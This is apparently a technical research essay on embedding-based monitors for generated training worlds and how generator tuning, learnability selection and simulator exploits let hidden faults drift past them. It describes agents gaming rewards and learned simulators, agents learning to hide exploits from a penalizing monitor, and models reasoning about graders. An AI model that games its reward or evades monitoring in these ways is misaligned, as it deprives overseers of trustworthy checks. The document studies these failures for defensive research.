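| Alternating between two extremes | Only cottages and warehouses | Chen and colleagues observed this in city recommendations |
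| Adding meaningless content | Random text in a task description | Chen and colleagues observed this in a language model |
| Rewording | "Bring the mug" instead of "fetch the cup" | Inferred; probably weak where the encoder places paraphrases close together |
| Surface texture | Loud wallpaper | Inferred from attacks that push photographs' embeddings away from their starting points |
| Visual noise | Speckled walls | Barthet and colleagues saw noisier buildings with an untrained encoder; inferred for trained ones |

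Simple preprocessing can remove some of the rewording in program code. *CreativeBench* (2026) normalizes spacing and discards changes to comments before comparing short character sequences in two programs. Renaming a variable would still change those sequences.

### Rewarding distance and typicality together

A novelty score pushes a generator toward false novelty, whereas an outlier monitor rejects worlds with distant embeddings. A generator optimized to pass the monitor may therefore drift toward false typicality, producing worlds that differ in consequential ways but have ordinary embeddings.

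Suppose a developer rewards a generator for each house's distance from the nearest reviewed house, but also uses a monitor that rejects any house whose distance exceeds 0.40. A rejected house gets no reward. The figures below are invented.

| House | Distance | Reward | What the robot can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of a reviewed house | 0.02 | 0.02 | Nothing new |
| Reviewed house with stairs added | 0.25 | 0.25 | To climb stairs |
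| Reviewed house with loud wallpaper | 0.39 | 0.39 | Nothing new |
| The same wallpaper and a wall without a collision shape | 0.39 | 0.39 | To walk through walls |
| Greenhouse with ladders and sliding doors | 0.55 | 0 | To climb ladders and slide doors |

The two houses with loud wallpaper get the highest reward, while the greenhouse, which is the most instructive, gets none. The reward does not distinguish the working house from the faulty one, so if leaving out the collision shape saves the generator some code, the faulty house is favored.

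This system selects for houses just inside the monitor's limit and for the easiest way of getting there. The pressure is weaker if the developer requires only a minimum distance, as the duplicate filters described earlier do. With a minimum of 0.15, the stairs and the wallpaper would both pass, and neither would be rewarded more than the other. But the greenhouse would still fail, and the faulty wall would still pass.

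### Language models as judges

The usual reply is to have a language model judge whether a world is interestingly different. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for simulated robots. It keeps an archive of tasks the robot has learned or failed. A language model is given a few similar tasks from the archive and generates a new one, which another model turns into code for a physics simulator. The system then uses embeddings to retrieve the archived tasks most similar to the new one. A language model compares them, and the system discards the new task if the model rates it uninteresting. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a similar filter, which retrieves three tasks and is meant to reject variants such as a math problem with different numbers.

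In OMNI-EPIC, the judge can identify a combination of known tasks that an embedding would score as new, but only if retrieval supplies those known tasks for comparison. If the embedding of "fetch the cup and open the door" is far from those of "fetch the cup" and "open the door", retrieval may not return either task.

Faldor and colleagues' results are hard to interpret. In one run with robot training, the judge rejected only one of 23 tasks, which could mean that the proposals were good or that the judge was lenient. A longer run produced groups of similar tasks, such as retrieving objects in different settings with time limits of three or five minutes. The researchers suggest that these variations could make agents more robust.

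They also found that the full system covered more of an embedding map than versions without the archive or the interest judgments. But false novelty could also raise this coverage, because it is measured with embeddings. Their measure of progress counts only tasks that a language model rates as interesting, so it favors a system that already selects tasks that way.

Some independent evidence favors language-model judges. *Is It Novel and Why?* (2026) tested them on patent claims that had misled a trained classifier, and they did about as well as on ordinary claims. They therefore did not seem to rely on the same superficial cues as the classifier, though the test had only 278 examples. *AlienBench* (2026) gave three judges explicit yes-or-no rules for recognizing structural novelty, and their agreement was 0.913, where 1 is perfect. Precise questions probably help, although judges can agree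 and still be wrong.

Without such rules, verdicts can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge which of two research ideas was more novel. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, without saying which, could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Accuracy shifted by more than 50 percentage points and sometimes fell below chance. Retrieving related work or allowing more reasoning helped little. The judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so current models may be more consistent, and the results may not apply to generated worlds. Developers should test whether rewording the prompt changes a judge's verdicts.

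A judge may also be wrong about what the agent has already learned. In another Crafter experiment, Zhang and colleagues added tasks that were synonyms of existing ones, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labeled them boring, but the agent had to learn each one separately because it could not recognize synonyms. When the researchers explained this in the prompt, the number of tasks the agent learned rose from 307 to 393.

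None of these tests involved training a generator against the judge. Zhang and colleagues expect that such training could eventually make the judge a poor guide to what is interesting, and suggest updating it with human feedback. *CreativeGame* (2026) warns that games optimized for a language model's approval may "sound creative" without playing differently. It also finds that models tend to give 7 out of 10 whatever they are judging. Its reward therefore relies mostly on changes to a game's mechanics and subtracts points for purely cosmetic changes.

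*Can AI Detect Life?* (2026) gives a clear example of search gaming a learned score, though the score came from a small classifier. The researchers trained the classifier to recognize programs that copy themselves, then searched for programs that raised its confidence. Every high-confidence program the search found was a false positive.

Selection through a judge can still work when a second score keeps the results useful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an AI system proposed training methods for reducing bad behavior in models. A Claude Sonnet 5 judge had to find each proposal surprising enough before the system could try it, and the system could resubmit without limit. The same judge rated the resulting methods as more novel than those from an unfiltered search. They also reduced sycophancy more, and reduced power seeking equally well.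 For generated worlds, the second score would be a separate test of what agents learn.

### Novelty in what the agent experiences

Another approach checks whether a world makes the agent do anything new. POET, a system for training agents on obstacle courses, compared the parameters that described each course. Its successor, Enhanced POET, compared how a population of agents ranked on each course, so changing a course's color would not count as novel if the ranking stayed the same.

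Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, compare the agent's experiences directly. Their method, CENIE, records pairs of states and actions, meaning the situations the agent was in and what it did there. It fits a probability distribution $p$ to the agent's recent pairs, then runs the agent in a new world and computes

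$$\text{novelty}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(s_t,a_t)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ of $N$. If a tenth of the pairs become a hundred times less likely and the rest stay the same, novelty rises by $0.1\times\log 100$, or about 0.46.

The researchers added this score to two methods that choose worlds by regret, an estimate of how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. For a simulated two-legged walker, training's coverage of a map of states and actions rose from 43.4% to 55.3% with one method and from 42.5% to 47.6% with the other. Agents also did better in new worlds. On mazes much larger than those in training, one method's success rate rose from under 10% to nearly 50%.

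If the state consists of positions and joint angles, new wallpaper cannot raise the score unless it changes what the agent does, but if the state consists of camera images, the wallpaper can affect the score directly. Like any measure computed from rollouts, the score also depends on which actions the agent tries.

Broken physics could raise CENIE's novelty score. A robot that walks through a wall may reach positions it has never occupied, so CENIE would probably rate the faulty house as more novel than the sound one. Teoh and colleagues did not test worlds with such faults.

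## Whether training for agent learning causes drift by itself

Even when developers don't use the monitor in training, they still tune the generator for something, often how much an agent learns in its worlds. Whether this causes incidental drift depends on whether faulty worlds score well on the measures they use.

### Regret and learnability

A generator rewarded for making agents fail could simply make every task impossible. Researchers therefore often reward regret, the gap between the best possible performance in a world and the agent's own:

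$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta)-U(\pi,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ describes the world, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that world, and $U$ is the average reward a policy earns. Regret is zero in an impossible world because even the best policy fails, and in a mastered world because the agent already matches the best policy.

The best policy is usually unknown, so developers estimate regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes two common estimates. Positive value loss averages how much better than expected the agent does during a run, counting anything worse than expected as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo is the best result the agent has achieved in a world minus the result it expects.

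A world's learnability score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent succeeds in that world. The score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to zero when it always or never succeeds. *No Regrets* (2024) introduced a method that samples many random worlds and trains the agent on those with the highest learnability.

None of these scores depends on whether the world is sound. Regret is the gap between an agent's result and the best possible result under the world's rules, even if those rules include a fault such as a missing collision shape. Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching a cup, which starts at 1 and shrinks by about 1% with each step. The route through the door takes 100 steps. In a faulty house, the robot can also go through a wall and reach the cup in 30 steps. A robot that always uses the door earns 0.37 in both the sound house and the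 faulty one. That is the best possible result in the sound house, so its regret there is zero. In the faulty house the best possible result is 0.74, so its regret is 0.37.

The estimates have the same problem. The first time the robot gets through the wall by accident, it does better than expected, which raises positive value loss. Maximum Monte Carlo also rises because that run becomes the best result so far.

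### Generators that adapt to agents

In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a language model writes code that builds 3D worlds in Unreal Engine, and a second model learns to navigate them. The system feeds the navigator's success rate back to the builder. Difficulty has eight levels, set by route length and obstacle density, and the builder moves up a level once the navigator succeeds often enough. On a separate navigation benchmark, a navigator trained this way succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 72% after training at one fixed difficulty and 50% without training.

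This feedback doesn't change the builder's weights, which limits how far it can drift. But the builder saves tools and instructions that worked and reuses them later. If it saved a wall-building tool that omitted collision shapes, every later world built with that tool would have the same fault.

*SPADE* does change the weights. One language model designs an environment and writes a hint, then attempts the task with and without the hint. The gain from the hint estimates regret and makes up 40% of the model's reward as designer. The other 60% depends on the success rate without the hint and reaches its maximum when that rate is between 40% and 60%. Like learnability, this favors tasks that the agent completes about half the time. Training with *SPADE* raised the largest model's average score across eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning from 50.2 to 58.3, while the best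 fixed collection of environments raised it only to 53.0.

*SPADE* also found that the environments its designer produced changed during training. Early on, 25% of the physics environments printed the governing formula in their opening description, but by the end only 5% did. *SPADE* attributes this drop to training because the designer's instructions stayed the same. The change probably helped, since the agent then had to work out the formula, but it shows that rewarding a designer for agent learning can change an important trait of its environments.

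A diversity score would barely have shown this change. *SPADE*'s environments scored 0.68 for embedding diversity, close to the 0.70 for the run without designer training or memory. This is only weak evidence about monitors, because an outlier monitor doesn't measure diversity, and a text encoder might well detect that the formulas had disappeared.

### How a missing wall raises learnability

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from the far side of a house within a time limit, and it succeeds in 5% of attempts. If one wall has no collision shape, the robot can take a shortcut and succeeds in 50%. The learnability of the two houses is

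$$0.05\times0.95=0.0475\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.50\times0.50=0.25$$

The faulty house's learnability score is more than five times as high. Suppose 2% of a generator's houses have this fault and the robot succeeds 5% of the time in all the others. If the developer samples training houses in proportion to learnability, the faulty share rises to 9.7%. If the developer keeps only the most learnable tenth, it rises to 20%. A monitor that embeds frames from a camera route through the doors produces the same embeddings for both kinds of house.

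A success rate cannot distinguish the two houses because it counts every success the same. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about language models trained against automatic checkers. The expected reward depends only on how many answers the checker accepts, not on whether those answers are correct or exploits.

Discarding worlds that the agent never solves can make this worse. With 16 attempts per house, a robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing every attempt. The filter would therefore discard almost half of the difficult but sound houses and only about one in 65,000 faulty ones.

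Selecting for learnability can also favor sound houses over faulty ones. If the robot succeeds 50% of the time in a sound house and 95% of the time in a faulty one, the faulty house has lower learnability. The same happens once the robot can use the shortcut reliably, but by then it has already learned to walk through walls. Selection therefore favors this kind of fault mainly while most worlds are too hard for the robot, as they may be early in training or after the generator raises the difficulty.

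Selection also needs faults to act on. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which researchers told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from existing benchmarks for agents that use the command line. The models found exploits in 22% of the tasks. Agents that weren't told to cheat would probably find fewer, and these flaws were in automatic checks, not in walls. Still, exploitable faults appear to be common even in published environments.

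### How far a hidden trait could drift

The same reasoning applies to any trait that the monitor doesn't register. Let $L$ be a world's learnability, $Z$ the hidden trait and $M$ the monitor's score, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume that the three are jointly normal and that $L$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with $Z$ and none with $M$. If the developer keeps the fraction $q$ of worlds with the highest learnability, the average hidden trait shifts by

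$$\Delta Z=\rho\,\frac{\varphi(z_q)}{q}$$

where $z_q$ is the cutoff that a fraction $q$ of worlds exceeds, and $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve there. For the top 10%, $\varphi(z_q)/q$ is 1.755. With a correlation of 0.5, the hidden trait therefore shifts by 0.88 standard deviations. The monitor's score does not shift at all, because its correlation with learnability is zero. Animal breeders use similar arithmetic to predict how selecting for one trait changes another.

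Now suppose the developer retrains the generator on the selected worlds, and the new worlds are centered on the selected ones but vary as much as the original worlds did. After three rounds of selection and retraining, the trait has shifted by 2.6 standard deviations. If a world counts as faulty when its trait lies in what was originally the top 2%, the share of faulty worlds after retraining is:

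| Correlation between learnability and the trait | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 72% |

These correlations are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones. The result also depends on several assumptions:

- **The generator can reproduce the trait.** If a missing collision shape comes from a random error in the game engine, retraining will not make it more common. If the developer selects worlds but never retrains the generator, each batch shifts once and the shifts do not add up.
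- **Variety returns after each round.** If it doesn't, three rounds amount to keeping the best one in a thousand of the original worlds, and the shift is 1.7 standard deviations instead of 2.6.
- **The correlation stays the same.** It could shrink or change sign as the agent improves, as in the house where success rises to 95%.
- **Learnability has no connection with the monitor's score.** This is unlikely to hold exactly, since larger or more cluttered rooms are often both harder and visibly different. With a correlation of 0.2, the average monitor score would shift by 0.35 standard deviations per round.

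The last exception could help an operator notice that the generator had changed, because a shift of 0.35 would be obvious in the average of a thousand worlds even if each world passed individually. But the operator might see only that the rooms had become more cluttered and overlook the walls.

### An experiment with invisible ice

No published study appears to have tuned a world generator for agent learning and tracked both a hidden fault and an embedding-based monitor's score. The nearest measurement is in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, where Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) trained agents to drive on simulated racetracks. Some sections had black ice, which made braking and acceleration impossible and did not appear in the images the agent received. On average, about 6% of each randomly generated track was icy.

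One training method estimated the agent's regret on random tracks, saved the tracks with the highest estimates and trained the agent on them repeatedly. This agent encountered less ice than agents trained on random tracks, although nothing in the method referred to ice. The researchers think this happened because agents earn more reward on ice-free tracks and the regret estimates increase with reward.

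The agent drove worse as a result. On Formula 1 tracks with the usual amount of ice, it scored 543 on average, while an agent trained with the same selection method but with ice redrawn at its natural rate on every selected track scored 618. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

In their second task, an agent had to choose between an apple and a banana without knowing which was correct. The apple was correct in 70% of the original levels, but the reward was 10 for a correct banana and 3 for a correct apple, so always choosing the banana was best. Regret-based selection made the share of apple levels fluctuate widely during training, and the agent never learned to choose the banana consistently. When the researchers held the share at 70%, the agent learned to choose the banana whenever it completed a level.

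Jiang and colleagues prove that such shifts change the best policy only if the agent cannot infer the hidden trait from what it has observed. The proof assumes that selection never removes any kind of world entirely. A robot that could tell which walls were solid might learn to use doors in sound houses and shortcuts in faulty ones. If the walls look identical, it has to guess, and its best guess depends on how common faulty walls were in training.

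These experiments selected worlds from a fixed random generator and involved no encoder. A recording could also reveal ice indirectly, by showing a car sliding off the road. But the experiments show that selecting for regret can shift a trait that is invisible in the agent's images, without any pressure from a monitor. They also show that the direction of the shift is hard to predict, since the paper's opening example is a training method that would make ice more common.

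### Other failures of these scores

Researchers have found other ways these scores select poor worlds. Some would be easy to see, but others depend on details that an embedding may not capture.

Mead and colleagues report that positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo tend to favor worlds the agent already solves most of the time. Their own estimate instead favors worlds where the agent falls short of what it seemed able to achieve. These worlds are harder, but an impossible world can also score highly if the agent overestimates what it can achieve there. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any world the agent has never solved.

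They also tested mazes containing a key and a locked door. In some mazes the door blocks the only route to the goal, so the agent needs the key. In others it can walk around the door. Learnability did poorly at selecting training mazes here, possibly because it depends only on whether the agent succeeds, not how. Both kinds of maze contain the same objects, and only their positions determine whether the agent needs the key. CLIP often fails to distinguish details such as position.

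The table gives a judgment about each failure. None of the studies tested whether an embedding-based monitor would detect it.

| Failure | Where researchers found it | Would appearance reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Favoring worlds the agent already solves | Common regret estimates | Usually not, because difficulty depends on the agent |
| Favoring impossible worlds | Mead and colleagues' estimate without its correction | Sometimes, if a wall visibly seals off the goal |
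| Missing the worlds that require a new skill | Learnability in key-and-door mazes | Only if the encoder captures the layout |
| Scoring mastered and hopeless tasks alike | An alternative reward tested in *SPADE* | Usually not |
| Changing the amount of black ice | Regret-based selection of racetracks | Not from pictures of the track |
| Producing the same task repeatedly | *SPADE* without its source texts | Yes |

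In the last case, the designer produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row, which an operator could easily notice without an encoder.

### What could hold drift down

Developers rarely select worlds on learnability alone. They also check that worlds work, restrict what the generator can change, or limit how far it can move from its original behavior. Each can reduce drift, but how much depends on what the checks and limits cover.

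*SimWorld Studio* checks for overlapping objects, unsupported objects and objects outside the world's boundaries whenever the builder changes something. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the builder, worlds made from text alone scored 0.99 out of 1 for avoiding overlaps, but worlds made from text and an image scored 0.86. A wall can pass the overlap test and still fail to stop a robot. The system also uses a navigation mesh, a map of where an agent can walk, to ensure that each task has a route. Unreal Engine normally computes this map from collision shapes, so the map would show a wall without one as open space, and the faulty house would pass as solvable.

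Checks work better when they target the fault itself. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that operate computers, scans the code that scores each task for known mistakes. One such mistake is giving credit for a report file without checking its contents, so an agent could earn points with an empty file. The scan rejects this code before any agent trains on it, so selection can't favor it. But a scan like this misses mistakes that nobody has listed.

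Keeping the simulator fixed removes many possible faults. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves an existing environment and its human-built success check unchanged. A language model reviews an agent's attempts, identifies a weakness and adds a layer that changes the starting state or the available actions and observations. The system then runs the agent again and rejects changes that make the task impossible or too easy. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, agents succeeded on 70.4% of unfamiliar tasks when they used lessons from the modified environments and 61.4% when they used lessons from the originals.

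A generator restricted in this way could not delete a wall's collision shape, but the added layer can still change how a world behaves. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the layer prevents the agent from cleaning a mug it isn't holding. That rule is sensible, but a faulty rule could block a legitimate action, and checking where the mug ends up would not detect the mistake.

In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) restrict the generator further. Their language model only moves and rotates furniture in existing rooms, and the system stops each object before it hits another. The layout could still drift, for example toward narrow passages, but an overhead picture would show that. They have not yet trained an agent in the modified rooms.

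The third safeguard is a limit on the KL divergence between the tuned generator and the original. In the normal model above, a limit of $D$ nats means learnability can rise by at most $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations, and a generator tuned only for learnability shifts the hidden trait by $\rho\sqrt{2D}$. With a limit of 0.1 nats and a correlation of 0.5, the trait shifts by 0.22 standard deviations and the share of faulty worlds rises from 2% to only 3.4%. This is good protection, but it also restricts the intended improvement, because learnability can rise by only 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 1.76 from keeping the top tenth of worlds.

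The limit must apply to whole worlds and always use the original generator as the reference, because small shifts can add up if the developer resets the comparison after each round. A limit per token, or word fragment, can be as misleading as the figure for the legal-reasoning model. Raising the share of faulty houses from 2% to 20% requires only about 0.3 nats per house. Spread over a program of 20,000 tokens, that is 0.000015 nats per token, which would be easy to overlook.

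The ice experiments suggest that a more direct remedy is to take the hidden trait out of the generator's control. A trusted script could add a collision shape to every wall after the generator finishes a house and before the robot enters it. Selection could then not favor walls without collision shapes, however strongly it rewarded learnability, because every wall would have one. The developer would still have to know which traits to protect, and the script would not work in a learned simulator.

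## Whether agents can change what the monitor sees

A monitor that embeds rollouts evaluates a house using only what an agent recorded there, so its output can change while the house stays the same. This can happen without the agent intending it. An agent that always takes the same route leaves the other rooms unrecorded, and an agent that trains in a learned simulator may find errors in it that nobody anticipated. A more capable agent might work out that something is checking its recordings.

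### Where the agent goes

Suppose a house has ten rooms and a robot's rollouts cover two of them, so the monitor has no frames from the other eight. A single fault in a random room has an 80% chance of being in one of those eight. With five faults in independently chosen rooms, there is a 33% chance that the monitor gets no frames from any faulty room.

Coverage tends to shrink as the agent specializes. Early in training, a robot that wanders at random might cover six rooms, and the chance of missing all five faults would be 1%. Once it knows where the cup is and walks straight there through two rooms, the chance rises to 33%. Extra rollouts help only if they take different routes. Ten rollouts that each covered a random fifth of the house would together reach about 89% of it, but ten from a specialized agent may all show the same two rooms.

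Specialization also changes how much each room counts in the rollout's average embedding, even among rooms the robot still visits. If a strange-looking room falls from 20% of the frames to 1%, it shifts the average by a twentieth as much, and the resulting cosine distance shrinks to roughly 1/400 of what it was. The house would seem to become more ordinary during training even though nothing in it had changed.

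Faults in rooms a robot never enters do no harm if the monitor embeds the same rollouts the robot trains on and nobody reuses the house, because the robot learns nothing from those rooms. If the house is reused, another robot may take a different route through it. And if the monitor relies on a fixed camera route, or on explorers built for auditing, the training robot can enter rooms that the monitor did not cover.

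In a learned simulator, the agent's actions also affect how faithful the world is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o's runs of SciWorld, a text game about science tasks, to train a language model to imitate the game. Other agents then played in the imitation, and the researchers replayed their actions in the real game. GPT-5's replayed actions succeeded 87% as often as it did when playing the real game directly, compared with only 49% for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The researchers think weaker agents stray further from the runs the simulator learned from.

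Training the simulator on runs by four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio to 0.81 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.87 to 0.75. GPT-4o-mini's ratios are uncertain because its replayed actions succeeded on only 6% and 10% of tasks. Still, a simulator that works well for one agent may work badly for another, so a check based on one agent's rollouts may not hold for others.

### How agents exploit a learned simulator

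The classic example is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained an agent to dodge fireballs in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 runs by an agent that acted at random. An encoder compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and a second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. A new agent then trained entirely in a simulation built from these predictions. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to about 2,100.

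In early experiments, this agent exploited errors in the learned game. It found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting, and others that sometimes made a fireball vanish as it began to form.

Raising a setting called temperature made the learned game more random. The researchers trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then tested each agent in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
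|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions, no training | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, agents scored almost perfectly in the learned game and slightly worse than random in the real one. At 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it needed no trick to survive. Higher temperatures added randomness, which made the learned game's errors harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the game too hard to learn from.

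An embedding-based monitor might well have missed this. A room without fireballs looks like any quiet moment in the real game, so each frame would probably have an ordinary embedding. The absence of fireballs was unusual only because it lasted for the whole run.

Simulators have improved greatly since then, but agents still learn from the simulators' errors. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a language agent in a simulated version of WebShop, an online store where the agent must buy a product that meets a request. Another language model generated the store's pages and judged each purchase. Between updates 30 and 75 of training, the number of failed purchases that the simulator counted as successes rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 attempts. The number of successful purchases it counted as failures stayed between 8 and 12.

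Part of this rise may have occurred because the agent was completing more purchases. But the false successes also harmed training. After 120 updates, the agent fully met the request in 51.5% of test tasks, compared with 65.0% for an agent trained in the real store. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues corrected only the false successes in a random half of the training groups, and the final success rate was 60.5% instead of 45.0%.

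Simulators that generate video make similar mistakes. In *DreamTrue* (2026), older simulators made four robot policies look more successful than they were by showing failed grasps as completed. The error was worst for weak policies. According to the line fitted to the results, a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the problem. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under the real rules $T$, and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ its expected reward in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies for which

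$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\qquad\text{but}\qquad J_{\hat T}(\pi')>J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

The paper proves that when the set of possible policies is large enough, a simulator is unexploitable only if it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or if either the simulator or reality gives every policy the same reward. This is less serious than it sounds, because reversing the order of just two policies makes a simulator exploitable, even if the two barely differ and training would never reach either.

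In practice, training in an imperfect simulator often helps. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that a real robot's success rate rose by 20 percentage points after training in a simulator adjusted to follow real physics more closely. With the unadjusted simulator, the gain was 12 points smaller, or about 8 points. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained their simulator on runs by the improved policy, because the policy had moved away from the behavior in the simulator's original training data. With this and other safeguards, the success rate on one real robot arm rose from 51% to 80%.

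### Whether exploits look typical

No published study appears to have measured whether a trained agent's exploits look typical to an encoder that monitors recordings. Two studies from November 2026 come close, but their results suggest opposite answers.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planning instead of training. Their planner tried 300 action sequences per round in a learned simulator and favored those whose predicted outcome had an embedding close to that of a goal picture. In a task of steering through a door between two rooms, the plan worked on 56% of problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, even though the simulator predicted that the plans kept getting closer to the goal.

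For problems the planner had solved at some point, the researchers then tried to separate plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working. They used the distance from the predicted final embedding to its nearest neighbor in the training data, much as an outlier monitor would. The AUROC was 0.47, and 0.46 for a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, so the distance was no better than guessing. Nearly all the failed plans had predicted final embeddings as close to the training data as real frames were.

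Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found the opposite with walking policies for a four-legged robot. Policies trained in three of Singh's learned simulators earned average rewards of 3.8 to 5.1 in those simulators, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the original developers' simulator. But in a conventional physics simulator, Singh's policies fell in every test episode, while the policy trained in the developers' simulator fell in 10%. The recordings used to train Singh's simulators contained no falls, so these simulators almost never predicted one. The failed policies' simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times farther from the training data than those of a policy that walked well. An outlier monitor using the same measurements would probably have flagged them.

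The results may differ because the agents had different goals. Tian and colleagues had the planner aim for the embedding of a real picture, which pulls the predicted ending toward familiar embeddings whether or not the plan works. Singh's policies were rewarded mainly for walking as commanded, so nothing kept them near recorded states. If this explanation is right, exploits look typical mainly when the agent is rewarded for typical-looking results, such as a robot rewarded whenever its camera image resembles a tidy kitchen. The comparison is loose because Singh measured distances between body readings and commands, not image embeddings.

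The encoder can also make an unfamiliar world look familiar. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a simulator that reconstructed a new maze with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from its training data. A monitor using that encoder could mistake the new maze for the training maze. However, Hansen and Wang found that errors were concentrated in situations the simulator had rarely encountered. Three internal signals, including disagreement between repeated predictions, tracked those errors well, but no agent was optimizing against the signals.

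Tian and colleagues had more success by checking actions. They trained a small network to estimate the combined movement that should have led from one predicted state to the next. Penalizing plans that didn't match the estimate raised the final success rate in the door task from 39% to 76%. A monitor that embeds only frames cannot make this comparison, because it doesn't have the actions.

### Watching an agent or penalizing it

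An agent responds differently if the monitor's score affects its reward. Let $r$ be the reward for the task, $s$ the monitor's measure of how unusual the rollout looks, and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. The agent is trained to maximize

$$r-\lambda s$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, the monitor doesn't affect the agent's reward. The agent gains nothing by looking ordinary, so whether its exploits look ordinary or strange will depend on the task. If it finds an exploit that looks strange, the monitor should raise more alarms as the agent learns to use it.

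An agent penalized for unusual frames can either avoid the fault or exploit it less visibly. The robot in the earlier example earned 0.37 by taking the door and 0.74 by walking through a faulty wall. With a penalty of 0.05 per unusual frame, it would earn only 0.24 if walking through the wall recorded ten such frames, so it would do better to use the door. But if it looked at the floor on the way through and recorded only three, it would earn 0.59, so training would favor going through the wall while looking at the floor.

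The monitor would raise fewer alarms in both cases, but only a robot that still used the wall would do much better in the faulty house than in one without the fault. Discarding flagged rollouts before training could have a similar effect.

Penalizing policies for unreliable video can help. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies in a video simulator and reduced the reward whenever a detector judged the video unreliable. The detector used the robot's actions and embeddings from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. The trained policies succeeded on 63.7% of tasks on average, compared with 60.9% for the best alternative.

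On 50 short clips that people had labeled, the detector had an AUROC of 0.94. A measure of image quality alone scored 0.31, so the unreliable clips tended to look better than the reliable ones. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the policies learned to fool the detector.

Penalties can also backfire. Singh trained a policy in another simulator and penalized it whenever the simulator's five predictors disagreed. The penalty outweighed any reward the robot could get by walking, so the policy learned to end each episode at once, and episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. Such a policy would trigger few alarms, but the robot would learn nothing useful.

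### Agents that reason about the monitor

OpenAI reports that recent language models sometimes reason about how their work will be graded, and one model guessed that an embedding might be used to classify its answer. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to pass the monitor, as with monitors of chains of thought. An agent might therefore try to keep its rollouts looking ordinary if it suspected an embedding-based monitor and gained by passing it.

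Skeptics can reply that most agents in training have neither the incentive nor the information to change what the monitor sees. A policy that turns camera images into joint movements has no concept of a monitor. A language agent may have one, but it usually doesn't know the encoder, the reference set or the threshold, and if the monitor only records results, the agent gains nothing by passing. Reasoning about grading also seems rare in ordinary use, where OpenAI confirmed it in at most about 0.03% of the samples it checked. It may be more common in training.

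This is a good reason to expect little deliberate evasion from most agents today. It is a weaker reason when the monitor's score affects the reward, because an agent can then learn to evade the monitor without being aware of it. Accidental exploits are also still possible. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, whose controller had only 1,088 adjustable numbers, learned to make fireballs vanish.

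## Whether a held-out encoder catches what the first one misses

A developer uses a held-out encoder only for checking, so its scores never influence training or selection. Suppose a developer tunes a house generator against a monitor built on CLIP, then checks the finished houses with a second monitor built on another encoder. The second monitor adds less the more often both monitors miss the same faults.

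If each monitor misses a faulty house with probability $p$, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, both miss it with probability

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 10%, that is 1% if the misses are independent and 5.5% if their correlation is 0.5.

The correlation matters even more after tuning. Suppose tuning has removed every fault the first monitor can detect. The second monitor would catch 90% of the remaining faulty houses if the two monitors' misses were independent, but only 45% if the correlation were 0.5.

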